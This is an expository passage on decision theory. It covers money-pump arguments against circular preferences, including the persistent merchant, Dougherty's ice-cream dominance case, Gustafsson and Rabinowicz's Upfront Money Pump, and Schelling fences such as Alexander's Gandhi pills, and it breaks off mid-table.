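Rabinowicz defines preference in terms of an isolated choice, which needn't involve a trade. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it now judges that X, and not Y, would be worth choosing in a hypothetical situation where it had to take one of them.

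This definition suggests a test in which an agent that owns neither A nor C chooses once between a full sack of A and 0.95 of a sack of C, with no further offers. The myopic chooser takes the C. So does the sophisticated chooser, because it has no later trades to consider, and so does the taxed agent, because it makes no swap that could be taxed. When the choice is repeated with smaller and smaller amounts of C, all three switch to A at 0.9 of a sack. The switch also comes at 0.9 for the other two pairs, and the three results together form a cycle. The test involves no fees or trades, so an agent's refusal to trade can't count against the result.

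An agent can also pay repeatedly without having circular preferences. In an example from the comments on *a confusion about preference orderings*, someone likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap every Saturday and every Monday. They spend $104 a year switching between the same two shirts, but their preferences aren't circular, because each payment buys the shirt they want for that day. The professor who trades over the summer does have circular preferences, since all three contracts are for the same academic year.

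A merchant can easily give an agent something close to an isolated choice by making a single offer and leaving town. This matters because a critic who trusts only actual trades may still object that an agent surrounded by merchants never faces an isolated choice. A sophisticated chooser accepts such an offer at any fee below 10 per cent, whichever of the three goods it holds. If three merchants each made one to a different copy of this agent, one holding A, one C and one B, together they would see every trade in the cycle.

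## A seller who repeats every refused offer

In every case so far, the agent could end the trading by refusing an offer. A sophisticated chooser relied on this when it took C for its A and then turned down B. Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but in 1997, while thinking about a draft by the philosopher Howard Sobel, he realised that a merchant who repeats refused offers could remove this protection. Brian Skyrms had made a similar point about Dutch books in 1993. He argued that foresight does not help the victim, because a cunning bettor has no reason to go home when the first bet is refused.

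The persistent merchant announces exactly three rounds, with one offer in each. Depending on what the agent holds, he offers C for A, B for C, or A⁻ for B, so only the last swap costs the agent anything. If the agent accepts, he offers the next swap in the following round, and if it refuses, he repeats the same offer. He leaves after the third round regardless of what the agent has done.

The agent's final holding depends only on how many offers it accepts. It keeps A if it accepts none, and finishes with C after one trade, B after two and A⁻ after three. So it can still keep A without paying, but it now has to refuse three times.

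### Working back from the third round

In the third round, the agent holds A, C or B, depending on its earlier choices. This is the merchant's last offer, and in each case the agent prefers the item offered to the one it holds, so it accepts.

In the second round, the agent holds C if it accepted the first offer. If it swaps C for B, it will then swap B for A⁻. If it refuses, the merchant will offer B again in the third round, and the agent will accept and end up with B. It is therefore choosing between A⁻ and B, and it accepts the second-round swap because it prefers A⁻.

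If the agent refused the first offer, it still holds A in the second round. Accepting C now would lead to B in the third round, while refusing would lead to C. It prefers B to C, so it accepts here too.

In the first round, the agent knows it will accept both later offers whatever it does now. Accepting leads to three trades and A⁻, while refusing leads to two trades and B. The agent prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts and ends up paying for the good it started with.

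| Round | Holds | Offered | Ends with if it accepts | Ends with if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A⁻ | A⁻ | B |
| 3 | C | B | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A⁻ | B |
| 2 | A | C | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | A⁻ | B |

The agent would much rather keep A than pay for it, but it cannot choose to keep A in the first round. It would have to refuse three times, and the third offer would be a single swap of A for C with no trades after it. The agent prefers C to A, so it would accept that offer.

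Every comparison in the table is between neighbours in the cycle, so the persistent merchant can also exploit the agent whose preferences include a second cycle. That agent prefers A⁻ to C and made no trades in the ordinary pump.

If the merchant charges 5 per cent on every swap, the sophisticated chooser finishes with 0.857 of a sack of A, as a myopic chooser would. Even two rounds would leave it worse off by its own preferences, with 0.9025 of a sack of B instead of a full sack of A. Rabinowicz had shown that a sophisticated chooser never finishes with something it likes less than what it started with, but only by assuming that one refusal was enough to keep the starting good.

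### Any known number of rounds

Rabinowicz proves that the agent accepts every offer, however many rounds the merchant announces and however many goods the cycle contains. The proof works backward by induction: the agent accepts in the last round, and if it would accept in every round after a given one, it accepts in that round too.

The last round is easy, because the agent prefers what the merchant offers and expects nothing further. Now take any earlier round, with m rounds still to come after it, and suppose the agent has already made k trades. If it would accept all m later offers whatever it does now, its choice is between two totals:

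```
accept now:  k + m + 1 trades in all
refuse now:  k + m trades in all
```

The agent accepts one more trade because, for one more fee, it moves one step further round the cycle to something it prefers. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

The proof assumes that one more fee never reverses the agent's preference between neighbouring goods, however many fees it has already paid. A 5 per cent charge always meets this condition, but a flat charge of 0.05 of a sack stops meeting it after ten trades. With the flat charge, the proof therefore covers at most ten rounds.

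At 5 per cent a trade, an agent facing thirty rounds makes thirty trades and ends with about a fifth of its sack. If a refusal ended the trading, the same agent would refuse the first offer and keep everything. It still prefers a full sack to a fifth of one, but it never faces that choice. In the first round, it chooses between making thirty trades and ending with A, and making twenty-nine and ending with slightly more B.

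The induction has to start from a last round, so it doesn't apply to a merchant who might always come back.

### Trust after a mistake

By backward induction, the agent should accept every offer, but this conclusion depends on what the agent would do after refusing some. The tree has seven choice points, with one in the first round, two in the second and four in the third. An agent that always accepts passes through three of them. It could reach the other four only by refusing an offer it should have accepted.

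The economist Ken Binmore raised the standard objection to backward induction in 1987. It concerns these four points, because the method assumes that the agent would still trust its own rationality after a mistake. Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001) calls this assumption controversial. Elga and Gustafsson still call it dubious in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (2026), and they design their own pump to work without it. Their pump is aimed at people who care whether the odds of a bet are known.

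Rabinowicz answered this objection for the ordinary three-offer pump, where only the last choice comes after a mistake. He extended the answer to the persistent merchant in a note, but Dougherty points out that it fails there. An agent that refuses the first offer reaches the second round holding A, having already made a mistake, and still has to predict what it will do in the third round.

Rabinowicz replies that a single mistake doesn't establish a pattern. The agent could look back on repeated mistakes only in the third round, when it has nothing left to predict. Dougherty answers that this reply works only for agents who start out confident in their own rationality. Others might stop trusting their own rationality after a single mistake.

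Dougherty also thinks the problem can arise before any trading. In the first round, the agent has to predict what it would do in the third if it had refused twice. A lasting tendency to choose badly would explain those two refusals better than two unconnected mistakes would, so the agent may not expect to choose rationally in the third round. Rabinowicz told Dougherty that he considers the traditional objection more serious than this one, while Dougherty finds them equally serious.

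This kind of self-doubt would not save the agent. If it expects to refuse a third time after refusing twice, it expects to keep A by refusing throughout. That is better than ending with A⁻, so it should refuse the first two offers. But then those refusals would be sensible choices and no evidence that it tends to choose badly. It would have no reason to expect a mistake in the third round, where it would rather have C than A.

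Gustafsson gives a set of predictions that does block the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it took C in the first round, it would foolishly refuse B twice and finish with C. It also expects that if it refused the first offer, it would accept the next two and finish with B. Since it prefers B to C, it refuses the first offer. Accepting would have been irrational for this agent, so it expects to choose badly only after a mistake that it never makes. Its actual choices are all rational given what it expects.

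The agent does not do well, because it ends up with B when it could have kept A. But it hasn't paid for something it could have kept for free, so the merchant has not used it as a money pump.

These predictions are odd, because it's hard to see why accepting an offer the agent likes should make it refuse a better one twice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz suggest that irrational actions might corrupt an agent and become a bad habit, but their main point doesn't depend on how likely this is. A proof that the agent must accept the first offer has to rule out such predictions, and they show that a weaker assumption about trust isn't enough to do this.

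The weaker assumption is that the agent chooses rationally, and trusts itself to, at any point it can reach without a mistake. A proof by contradiction shows that refusing the first offer is irrational. If refusing were rational, the agent would still be choosing well in the second round, where it holds A. Refusing again could get it C at best, if it went on choosing well. Accepting would get it C straight away and the chance to swap it for B, so it would accept and finish with B.

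To complete the proof, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A⁻, which the agent prefers to B. But if refusing is rational, accepting may be a mistake, and the weaker assumption doesn't cover what the agent does after a mistake. The agent might stop at C, as Gustafsson's agent expects to, so there is no contradiction and the proof fails.

The persistent merchant can therefore exploit agents who would go on trusting themselves after a mistake. Over three rounds, that may well include most people who are confident in their own reasoning. But a defender of circular preferences can reply that a rational agent need not keep trusting itself after a mistake, and backward induction alone doesn't refute this reply. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later built a different money pump that avoids this objection, while Dougherty replaced backward induction with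 another kind of reasoning.

### A pint of each flavour

Dougherty's argument uses dominance. One option dominates another if the agent prefers its result whatever else happens. An agent with a dominant option doesn't need to predict its later choices, so it doesn't need to trust itself to make them rationally.

In Dougherty's new case, Jones owns one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. Her preferences are the same as before, with vanilla as A, chocolate as B and strawberry as C. Mr Whippee announces three deals:

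1. He will give her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a small fee.
2. He will give her a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry.
3. He will give her a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate.

Because Jones starts with all three flavours, she can accept or refuse each deal regardless of the others, which gives eight possible combinations.

| Row | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 | Vanilla | Strawberry | Chocolate | Fee |
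|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | paid |
| 2 | refuse | accept | accept | 2 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 3 | accept | accept | refuse | 0 | 1 | 2 | paid |
| 4 | refuse | accept | refuse | 1 | 0 | 2 | none |
| 5 | accept | refuse | accept | 1 | 2 | 0 | paid |
| 6 | refuse | refuse | accept | 2 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 7 | accept | refuse | refuse | 0 | 2 | 1 | paid |
| 8 | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

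Jones decides about the first deal by comparing rows in which she makes the same choices about the other two. If she will accept both of the others, she is choosing between rows 1 and 2. In row 1 she has an extra pint of strawberry, and in row 2 she has an extra pint of vanilla and the fee. She prefers strawberry to vanilla by more than the fee, so she prefers row 1. The difference is the same between rows 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, so she is better off accepting the first deal whatever she does later.

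For the second deal, the pairs are rows 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8. In each pair, accepting gives her a pint of chocolate instead of strawberry, and she prefers chocolate. For the third deal, the pairs are rows 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 5 and 7, and 6 and 8. Here accepting gives her vanilla, which she prefers to chocolate. She therefore accepts all three deals and finishes in row 1, with the same ice cream as in row 8 but less money.

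Jones foresees that accepting every deal will cost her the fee for nothing, and she would rather be in row 8 than in row 1. But refusing the first deal would not put her in row 8. If she expects to accept the other two, refusing the first would put her in row 2, which she likes less than row 1. If she expects to make some foolish choice later, the rows to compare are different, but accepting the first deal is still better.

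Her preferences are now in effect circular over everything she owns, as well as over single pints. She prefers row 7 to row 8, row 3 to row 7, and row 1 to row 3, but she also prefers row 8 to row 1.

The same argument works with the sacks of goods. Suppose an agent owns a full sack each of A, B and C, and a merchant offers to swap one sack of each good for 0.95 of a sack of the next. If the agent would make each swap whatever else it owned, it would make all three and end up with 0.95 of a sack of each.

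### Two limits of the dominance argument

Dougherty's argument requires Jones's preference between two flavours to stay the same whatever else she owns. He describes Smith, who has the usual cycle for single pints but orderly preferences whenever she holds at least two. The argument does not work against Smith, which Dougherty finds unsatisfying because her preferences also seem irrational to him.

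Smith may sound contrived, but a simple liking for variety would also defeat the argument. Suppose Jones wants as many different flavours as possible, and uses the cycle only to choose between collections with equally many. If she is going to refuse the other two deals, she should refuse the first as well, because accepting it would leave her without vanilla. If she is going to accept them, she should accept the first too, because refusing it would leave her without strawberry. Neither answer is better in every case, so she has to look ahead. She finds that accepting the first deal would lead her to accept the other two, to get back to one pint of each, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them. She is therefore choosing between row 1 and row 8, and she refuses.

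The argument also doesn't cover things that an agent can have only one of. The professor cannot hold all three posts for the same academic year, so the dean could not set up this pump. The dean could still use the persistent merchant's method, because it requires trading only one contract at a time.

The other limit is that Jones may hold her answers to the second and third deals fixed only if her answer to the first doesn't cause her to answer them differently. She holds them fixed when she compares row 1 with row 2. In Dougherty's example, accepting the first deal would cause her to accept the other two, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them. She should then compare row 1 with row 8, and because she prefers row 8, she should refuse the first deal.

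Dougherty thinks he can rule out such influence by assuming that Jones's choices don't change her later preferences, and that she makes each choice solely on the basis of her preferences, whether or not she reasons well from them. The first assumption seems fair, since the question is whether someone can keep circular preferences without paying for it.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that the two assumptions together are still not enough. Making one choice might damage her rationality in later ones, so that she perversely turns deals down because she prefers to accept them. If refusing the first deal had this effect, she would also refuse the other two and end up in row 8.

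This raises a milder version of the earlier worry about mistakes. Backward induction requires Jones to trust her future rationality, while dominance lets her expect any number of mistakes, as long as they don't depend on what she does now. Dougherty suggests that his assumption is less controversial, which seems right, although his argument applies to fewer kinds of preference. He presents the two arguments as complements.

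A binding commitment lets the first choice influence later ones, which the dominance argument excludes. Suppose Jones has a freezer with a time lock. If she refuses the first deal and sets the lock, she can't get at her ice cream until Mr Whippee has gone. She would still like to swap strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla, but she can't, so her later choices no longer depend only on her preferences, and she finishes in row 8. If she accepts the first deal and leaves the freezer open, she will accept the other deals too and finish in row 1.

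The lock adds an option that the original problem didn't contain, as Gustafsson argues about commitments in general, so Dougherty's reasoning still holds for a Jones without a lock. With a lock, she can accept at the start and finish in row 1, refuse with the freezer open and finish in row 2, or refuse and set the lock, which keeps her in row 8. She prefers row 8 to the other two, so she sets the lock.

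A commitment would also work against the persistent merchant. An agent that could bind itself to refuse all three offers would keep A, which it prefers both to the A⁻ it would get by accepting and to the B it would get by refusing only once. In either case, the agent would be willing to pay for the commitment if it cost less than the fee it expected to lose. Jones would then have paid the locksmith instead of Mr Whippee, leaving her with the three pints she started with and less money.

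## Paying at the outset to avoid later trades

An agent that would pay a locksmith to keep it from trading could instead pay the merchant to go away. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz based a money pump on that payment. They call it the Upfront Money Pump because the agent pays before any goods change hands.

The agent holds A, and the merchant announces three offers. He will first offer to leave at once for a small fee, and an agent that pays ends up with A⁻. If the agent refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A. If it refuses again, he will offer C in exchange for A. Accepting any offer ends the series, and an agent that refuses all three keeps A for free.

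```
choice 1 --refuse--> choice 2 --refuse--> choice 3 --refuse--> A
   |                    |                    |
 accept               accept               accept
   |                    |                    |
   A⁻                   B                    C
```

If the agent considered each offer on its own, it would accept only the last. Accepting the first would mean giving money away, and accepting the second would mean swapping A for something it likes less. But if the agent uses backward induction, it pays at the first offer to keep the A it already has. At the third offer, it would take C, because it prefers C to A. Refusing B at the second offer would therefore lead to C, and it prefers B to C, so it would take B. Refusing to pay at the first offer would therefore lead to B, and it prefers A⁻ to B.

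The dean could get the professor to pay at the outset by offering to leave the professor's contract alone for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer the associate post in exchange for the full professorship, and after that the assistant post. The professor would take the assistant post for the extra $1,000, and would take the associate post to avoid that outcome. The professor therefore pays the $20 to avoid ending up in the associate post.

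A myopic chooser does better. It pays nothing, refuses B and takes C, which it prefers to the A it started with. So foresight, which saved the agent money in the ordinary pump, costs it money here.

The merchant needs to know only the agent's preferences between neighbours in the cycle, because the agent compares no other goods. Suppose there are four goods, with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, and the agent holds A. The merchant offers to leave for a fee, and otherwise offers B, C and D in that order. The agent foresees that it would accept D at the last offer, so it would accept C before that to avoid ending up with D, and B before that to avoid ending up with C. It therefore pays at the start to keep A. In the ordinary pump with four goods, the point at which the agent stopped depended on preferences that the cycle left open.

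The fee can also be large. The agent with the sacks values 0.9 of a sack of each good as much as a full sack of the good it would trade for it. If the merchant's later offers are full sacks of B and C, the agent will give up just under a tenth of its A at the outset. But the merchant can charge more by making the later offers worse. He might announce that his last offer will be slightly more than 0.9 of a sack of C, and his second-to-last slightly more than 0.81 of a sack of B. The agent would still trade its A for that C and still prefer that B to that C, so it will settle for slightly more than 0.729 of a sack of A. It loses 27 per cent, the most a myopic chooser can lose in a full circle, and the merchant never has to hand over any B or C.

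### Why a mistake no longer matters

The objection that weakened the persistent merchant's pump may seem to apply to this one too. By backward induction, the agent should pay at the outset, so it could reach the second choice only by making a mistake. It would then still have to predict its third choice, and after one mistake it might not trust itself to choose well.

In the Upfront Money Pump, accepting an offer ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a decision problem BI-terminating if, at every choice point, the move that backward induction recommends leaves no further choices. Rabinowicz had already defended backward induction for this class of problems in *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998). The Upfront Money Pump belongs to the class because backward induction recommends accepting at all three points. The persistent merchant's pump doesn't, because accepting his first offer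 leads to the next one.

In a BI-terminating problem, the weaker assumption about trust is enough to prove that the agent must pay. This assumption is that the agent chooses rationally, and trusts itself to do so, at any point it can reach without making a mistake.

1. Suppose that refusing to pay is rational. The agent can then reach the second choice without a mistake, so it would choose rationally there and still trust itself.
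2. Suppose that refusing B at the second choice is rational too. The agent can then reach the third choice without a mistake, and would take C there. It foresees this at the second choice, so it is choosing between B and C. It prefers B, so refusing B is irrational after all.
3. The agent would therefore take B at the second choice. It foresees this at the first choice, so it is choosing between A⁻ and B. It prefers A⁻, so refusing to pay is irrational, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.
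4. Refusing to pay is therefore irrational, and the agent must pay.

As with the persistent merchant, the agent can't escape by expecting that making one mistake will lead it to refuse everything. If it expected to keep A by refusing to pay, refusing wouldn't be a mistake. The assumption would then apply at the second choice, where a rational agent that trusts itself takes B.

The same method failed against the persistent merchant because it couldn't determine what the agent would do after accepting his first offer. That problem doesn't arise in the Upfront Money Pump, which ends once the agent accepts an offer.

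The proof shows that refusing to pay is irrational, but it doesn't rule out that paying is irrational too, in which case the agent goes wrong whatever it does. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that one can consistently suppose that paying is rational. The agent may well expect to take B if it refuses, and given that expectation, paying is the better choice.

The proof does not cover an agent that doubts itself before it has made any mistake. A professor who expects to be too lazy to sign either of the later contracts should refuse to pay, and will keep A. This is little help to a defender of circular preferences, who needs to show that even a fully rational agent would escape the money pump.

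### A million dollars in one-cent steps

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a longer version of the pump, which they call ruinous. The merchant announces a very long list of offers, each costing a cent less than the one before.

| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| First | A, less $1,000,000.02 |
| Second | B, less $1,000,000.01 |
| Third | C, less $1,000,000.00 |
| Fourth | A, less $999,999.99 |
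| … | … |
| Third from last | A, less $0.03 |
| Second from last | B, less $0.02 |
| Last | C, less $0.01 |

The agent would keep A and all its money if it refused every offer. But it would take the last offer, since it would pay a cent to have C instead of A. It would therefore take the offer before that, since it would pay one more cent to have B instead of C, and so on back to the first offer. So it accepts the first offer and pays over a million dollars for A, which it already had.

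The list contains 100,000,002 offers. At one per second, the merchant would need more than three years to make them all, but he only has to make the first. In the earlier pumps, a merchant who charged very little per trade had to trade many times to take much, whereas here he collects all the small charges in a single payment.

A proof by contradiction would take a hundred million steps, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz suggest an induction on the length of the list. A rational agent accepts the offer on a list of one, which is C for a cent. Suppose it must also accept the first offer on a list of a given length, and the merchant adds a new offer at the front. If refusing the new offer were rational, the agent would reach the old list without having made a mistake and would accept the first offer there. But it prefers the new offer to that one, so refusing is irrational, and the agent needs no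 more trust in itself than it does with three offers.

The agent's preferences do have to be more robust. Whenever it prefers one of two adjacent options in the cycle, it must still prefer that option at an extra cost of one cent, however much it would already have paid for either. Few people's preferences would stay this way up to a loss of a million dollars. The professor, who earns $5,000 a year, would have stopped caring about academic rank long before that. But if the professor's preferences stay cyclic up to a loss of $400, the dean can start his list at $400.

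The ruinous version is one reply to Burros's 1974 complaint, mentioned by Gustafsson, that money pumps need not cause more than negligible losses.

### A sure gain that the agent turns down

Rabinowicz had come close to this design in 2001, in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*. The title refers to the centipede game, a two-player game whose decision tree has a long body with a leg at every choice. He wanted a problem in which an agent with foresight would defeat its own purposes even if it stopped trusting itself after a mistake.

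Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes the centipede as the ordinary pump with two changes. The merchant offers the goods in the opposite order, so each swap gives the agent something it likes less, and he pays the agent a small reward for each swap instead of charging a fee. As in the ordinary pump, a refusal ends the series. With ε for the reward, the rewards are too small to change the agent's mind:

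A ≻ B + ε ≻ C + 2ε ≻ A + 3ε

Suppose the merchant adds 5 per cent at every swap. He offers 1.05 sacks of B for the agent's sack of A, then 1.1025 sacks of C for the B, then 1.158 sacks of A for the C. The agent would want at least 1.11 sacks of the new good for each sack of the old, so it would refuse the third swap. Knowing this, it would expect to be left with C if it made the second swap, so it would refuse that too. It refuses the first for the same reason. It keeps its one sack of A, although accepting all three swaps would have left it with nearly 16 per cent more A.

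By backward induction, the agent should refuse at every point, and a refusal is final, so the centipede is BI-terminating. The agent misses a gain but loses nothing to the merchant. Rabinowicz suggested in 2014 that turning down a sure gain might be thought as bad as accepting a sure loss.

Gustafsson disagrees, because agents with orderly preferences sometimes have to turn down sure gains too. If a merchant's offers keep improving without end, an agent that takes any of them could have had more by waiting for the next. So a missed gain doesn't by itself show that an agent's preferences are irrational. If Gustafsson is right, the centipede is a weaker objection to an agent's preferences than a money pump is.

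Rabinowicz thought in both 2001 and 2014 that a BI-terminating problem could at worst make a cyclic agent miss a gain, and that nobody could use one to exploit the agent. The Upfront Money Pump is a counterexample because it replaces the reward the agent would have collected at the end with a charge at the start.

### Whether the agent could have kept A

The agent is accused of paying for something it could have kept for free. A natural reply is that it couldn't have kept A. At the first choice it can only pay or refuse, and if it refuses, its later self will trade A away. By paying, it chose the better of the two outcomes it could bring about. Gustafsson traces this objection to Howard Sobel, Teddy Seidenfeld and Lara Buchak.

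Levi raised a similar objection to the persistent merchant. In his view, the agent never picks an option when a better one is available, so its losses are a kind of tax on its preferences. He said that changing one's preferences to escape the tax is like deciding that grapes must be sour because they are out of reach.

Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational for an agent with these preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves. He replies, crediting Katie Steele, that the agent's circular preferences are the only reason it cannot end up with A. The agent could refuse the merchant three times. It expects to give A up because it prefers C to A, and to accept B first because it prefers B to C.

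We can test this reply by giving the same three offers to an agent that ranks the goods without a cycle. If it likes A best, it refuses every offer and keeps A. If it likes B best, it refuses to pay and takes B, and if it likes C best, it waits for C. In each case it gets its favourite without paying. The merchant therefore differs from a gangster who takes money for not breaking windows, since anybody with windows has reason to pay the gangster, while an agent with a ranking pays the merchant nothing and may end up with a good it prefers.

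Brian Hedden has defended agents who lose money over time by comparing their successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both may be perfectly rational and still end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson answers that the dilemma exists only because the players want different things. The self that pays the merchant and the self that would have taken C rank every pair of goods the same way, and the later self knows what the earlier one did, so they should have no trouble coordinating.

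Rabinowicz answered Levi differently. He imagined an agent that could settle all its answers to the persistent merchant at the start, but instead deals with each offer as it comes. The agent could refuse every offer, but it never considers that option. Levi replied that ignoring an available option is irrational, so the fault would lie in how the agent deliberates and not in what it prefers. Rabinowicz thought this too strict, because everybody ignores some options. He proposed the milder rule that an agent considering an action should also consider at least one available action that is sure to turn out better, if there is one.

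The agent facing the persistent merchant obeys this rule, since refusing everything is better than accepting everything but not better than accepting one particular offer. In the Upfront Money Pump, however, accepting the first offer is sure to lead to A⁻ and refusing everything to A. An agent that could settle all its answers at the start would break Rabinowicz's rule by not considering a complete refusal. So his answer to Levi doesn't apply to the pump he later helped to design, and the case against the agent there has to depend on Gustafsson's reply.

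### What the argument still assumes

Gustafsson sets out the assumptions he needs to get from this pump to the conclusion that circular preferences are irrational:

- A rational agent uses backward induction at any point it can reach without an irrational choice.
- A rational agent that knows the whole set-up doesn't pay for something it could have kept by walking away from every offer.
- If a rational agent prefers A to B, it also prefers some slightly worse version of A to B.
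- Decision-tree separability holds, so what is rational at a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.
- The set-up is possible.
- If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

He also takes it that the agent could carry out any plan in the tree if it intended to.

Two of these requirements conflict when an agent has cyclic preferences. Backward induction requires the agent to pay, but the ban on paying for what it could have kept forbids this, so the agent must violate one of them. By the last assumption, its preferences are then irrational even if it never meets a merchant. Gustafsson makes this assumption because he thinks whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. He therefore doesn't need to say how common such merchants are, or that people with cyclic preferences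 usually do badly.

Levi could accept the proof that the agent pays and still reject the ban, because an agent isn't at fault for paying when it can't secure anything better. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz take no position in their joint paper on whether exploitability shows that a preference is irrational. Others reject separability, since an agent that stuck to a plan of refusing every offer would keep A. An agent would also refuse to pay if it considered A⁻ worse when A had been available for free, or if it followed Ahmed's rule of self-regulation.

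The set-up is also not always possible. The agent has to know every offer in advance, and announcing some goods ruins them. If C is a surprise party, the merchant can no longer offer it once the agent knows it is coming.

As with the persistent merchant, the agent must also know which offer is the last. If the merchant might always make another offer, backward induction has no final choice to start from.

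## Gandhi's pills and endless offers: when a Schelling fence holds

An agent that can't reason back from a last offer needs another way to decide where to stop. It could pick a limit in advance and refuse to cross it. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander called such a limit a Schelling fence. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people who can't communicate settle on the same choice. They often pick whatever stands out, such as a round number, even if it has no other merit.

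Alexander's main example is an imaginary Gandhi. Someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, and he refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. The next offer is $1 million to take a milder pill, which would lower his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. He accepts, because a Gandhi with 99 per cent of his pacifism is unlikely to hurt anybody and he could give the money to charity. He then gets the same offer again.

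Suppose Gandhi is willing to go down to 95 per cent, for $5 million, but no further. By the time he decides about the sixth pill, he is at 95 per cent and cares a little less about pacifism than he did originally. If every Gandhi is willing to become five points more murderous, but no more, this one takes another five pills, and so does the next. He ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi, although he never wanted to change by more than five points at any stage.

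Gandhi could avoid this by refusing the first pill, but Alexander finds it odd to turn down $1 million over a change that hardly anyone would notice. He suggests a fence at five pills, which Gandhi could hold by swearing an oath to take no more. If Gandhi doesn't trust himself to keep the oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

The oath works only if Gandhi at 95 per cent still feels bound by it. The friend's threat works if Gandhi values the possessions more than the next five pills, since he loses them only once and could then go on to 90 per cent. With either the oath or the threat, he would still like to move the fence.

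### What the sixth pill leads to

Alexander's Gandhi keeps taking pills because he plans to stop after five without asking what he will want by then. A Gandhi who used backward induction would stop without an oath. Suppose there are a hundred pills, each removing one point of reluctance, and the offers end when he refuses one. With five points left, he would take all the remaining pills. With six left, he would refuse, because one more pill would lead him to zero, a drop of six points, which is one more than he would accept. From anywhere between seven and eleven, he would go down to six and stop. At twelve he would refuse again, because going down to six would also be a six-point drop.

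The stopping points are therefore the multiples of six. The original Gandhi takes four pills and stops at 96 per cent, with $4 million. If an oath to stop at five pills would hold, he could take one more.

If the pills never ran out and there were no limit to how murderous they could make him, the stopping points could be any series six points apart, such as 95, 89 and 83. Gandhi at 95 per cent would then have a reason to respect the fence at five pills, without needing an oath or a friend, as long as he expected crossing it to take him to 89. He would cross if he expected to stop at 90.

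Alexander's second example relies on an expectation of this kind. He is playing a computer game and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play look very attractive and would lose him little sleep, and at 12:10 the next ten minutes look just as good. He attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and then flattens out. To counter it, he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight. At midnight, he compares stopping with giving up the only limit he could believe in and probably playing all night, which scares him into turning off the computer.

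*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) argues that much of what people call willpower works in a similar way. A recovering alcoholic treats tonight's drink as a test case. Taking it would make it harder to believe they will stay sober later, so one drink puts the whole series of sober days at risk.

Hyperbolic discounting makes that series worth a lot. In the usual formula, a reward worth V now is worth V/(1 + kD) after a delay D, where k measures impatience. With k at 0.9 and D in days, a reward of 10 units ten days away is worth 1 unit now. Four such rewards, arriving ten days apart, are worth 2.15 in total, and ten are worth 3.08. If value instead fell by the same proportion every day, ten would be worth only 1.11.

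Ainslie cites an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, who let students choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. More of them chose the larger sum when they had to settle five such choices at once than when they made them separately. The same happened with pizza. The experimenters tied these choices together, but a person acting alone has to do so by predicting their own later choices, and can always find an exception. Ainslie observes that a drinker who makes an exception for New Year's Eve may go on to make one for birthdays, and then for Saturdays.

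He thinks a clear line between some and none helps. He reports that most smokers and about half of alcoholics manage to quit, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters, who can't draw their line at no food, keep the weight off. Food differs from tobacco in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much.

### A trader whose preferences never change

A fence looks equally useful to the agent with the sacks. If the agent thinks it can only keep its A or go all the way round the cycle, it won't trade. With a fence after the first trade, it could take the C and stop.

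But unlike Gandhi, this agent doesn't change what it wants as it trades. The professor differed from Ulysses in the same way. Gandhi at 100 per cent and Gandhi at 95 per cent disagree about whether 90 per cent would be acceptable. The trader prefers B to C before it has traded anything, so it already regards the second swap, taken by itself, as an improvement. It wants a fence before that swap only because it also prefers C to A and A to B, and doesn't want to end up with something worse than it started with.

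An agent that is told it will get three offers stops after one trade, even without a fence. A fence becomes useful when the agent hasn't been told how many offers there will be.

### A chain with no last offer

Suppose the merchant keeps making offers for as long as the agent accepts, charging 5 per cent each time, and leaves for good when the agent refuses. Rabinowicz mentions pumps that continue until the agent is ruined, which he calls indefinite, but sets them aside. Backward induction can't start here because there is no fixed last offer. We can still write down how the agent expects to answer every offer, and check whether it would want to give each answer if it expected to give the later ones. A prediction is stable if it passes this check.

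As with announced offers, the agent prefers the result of one more trade to what it holds now, but it prefers what it holds now to the result of two more trades.

The prediction that the agent will never trade isn't stable. If the agent would refuse every later offer, accepting this one leads to exactly one trade, so it accepts.

The prediction that it will always trade isn't stable either. After ninety trades it would have less than a hundredth of a sack, and the amount would go on shrinking. An agent that expected this would keep what it had.

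Now suppose the agent expects to accept the odd-numbered offers and refuse the even-numbered ones, or the reverse. The table shows where accepting each offer would lead.

| Offer | Holds | Accepts odd, refuses even: result of accepting | Refuses odd, accepts even: result of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 A | 0.95 C, so accept | 0.9025 B, so refuse |
| 2 | 0.95 C | 0.857 A, so refuse | 0.9025 B, so accept |
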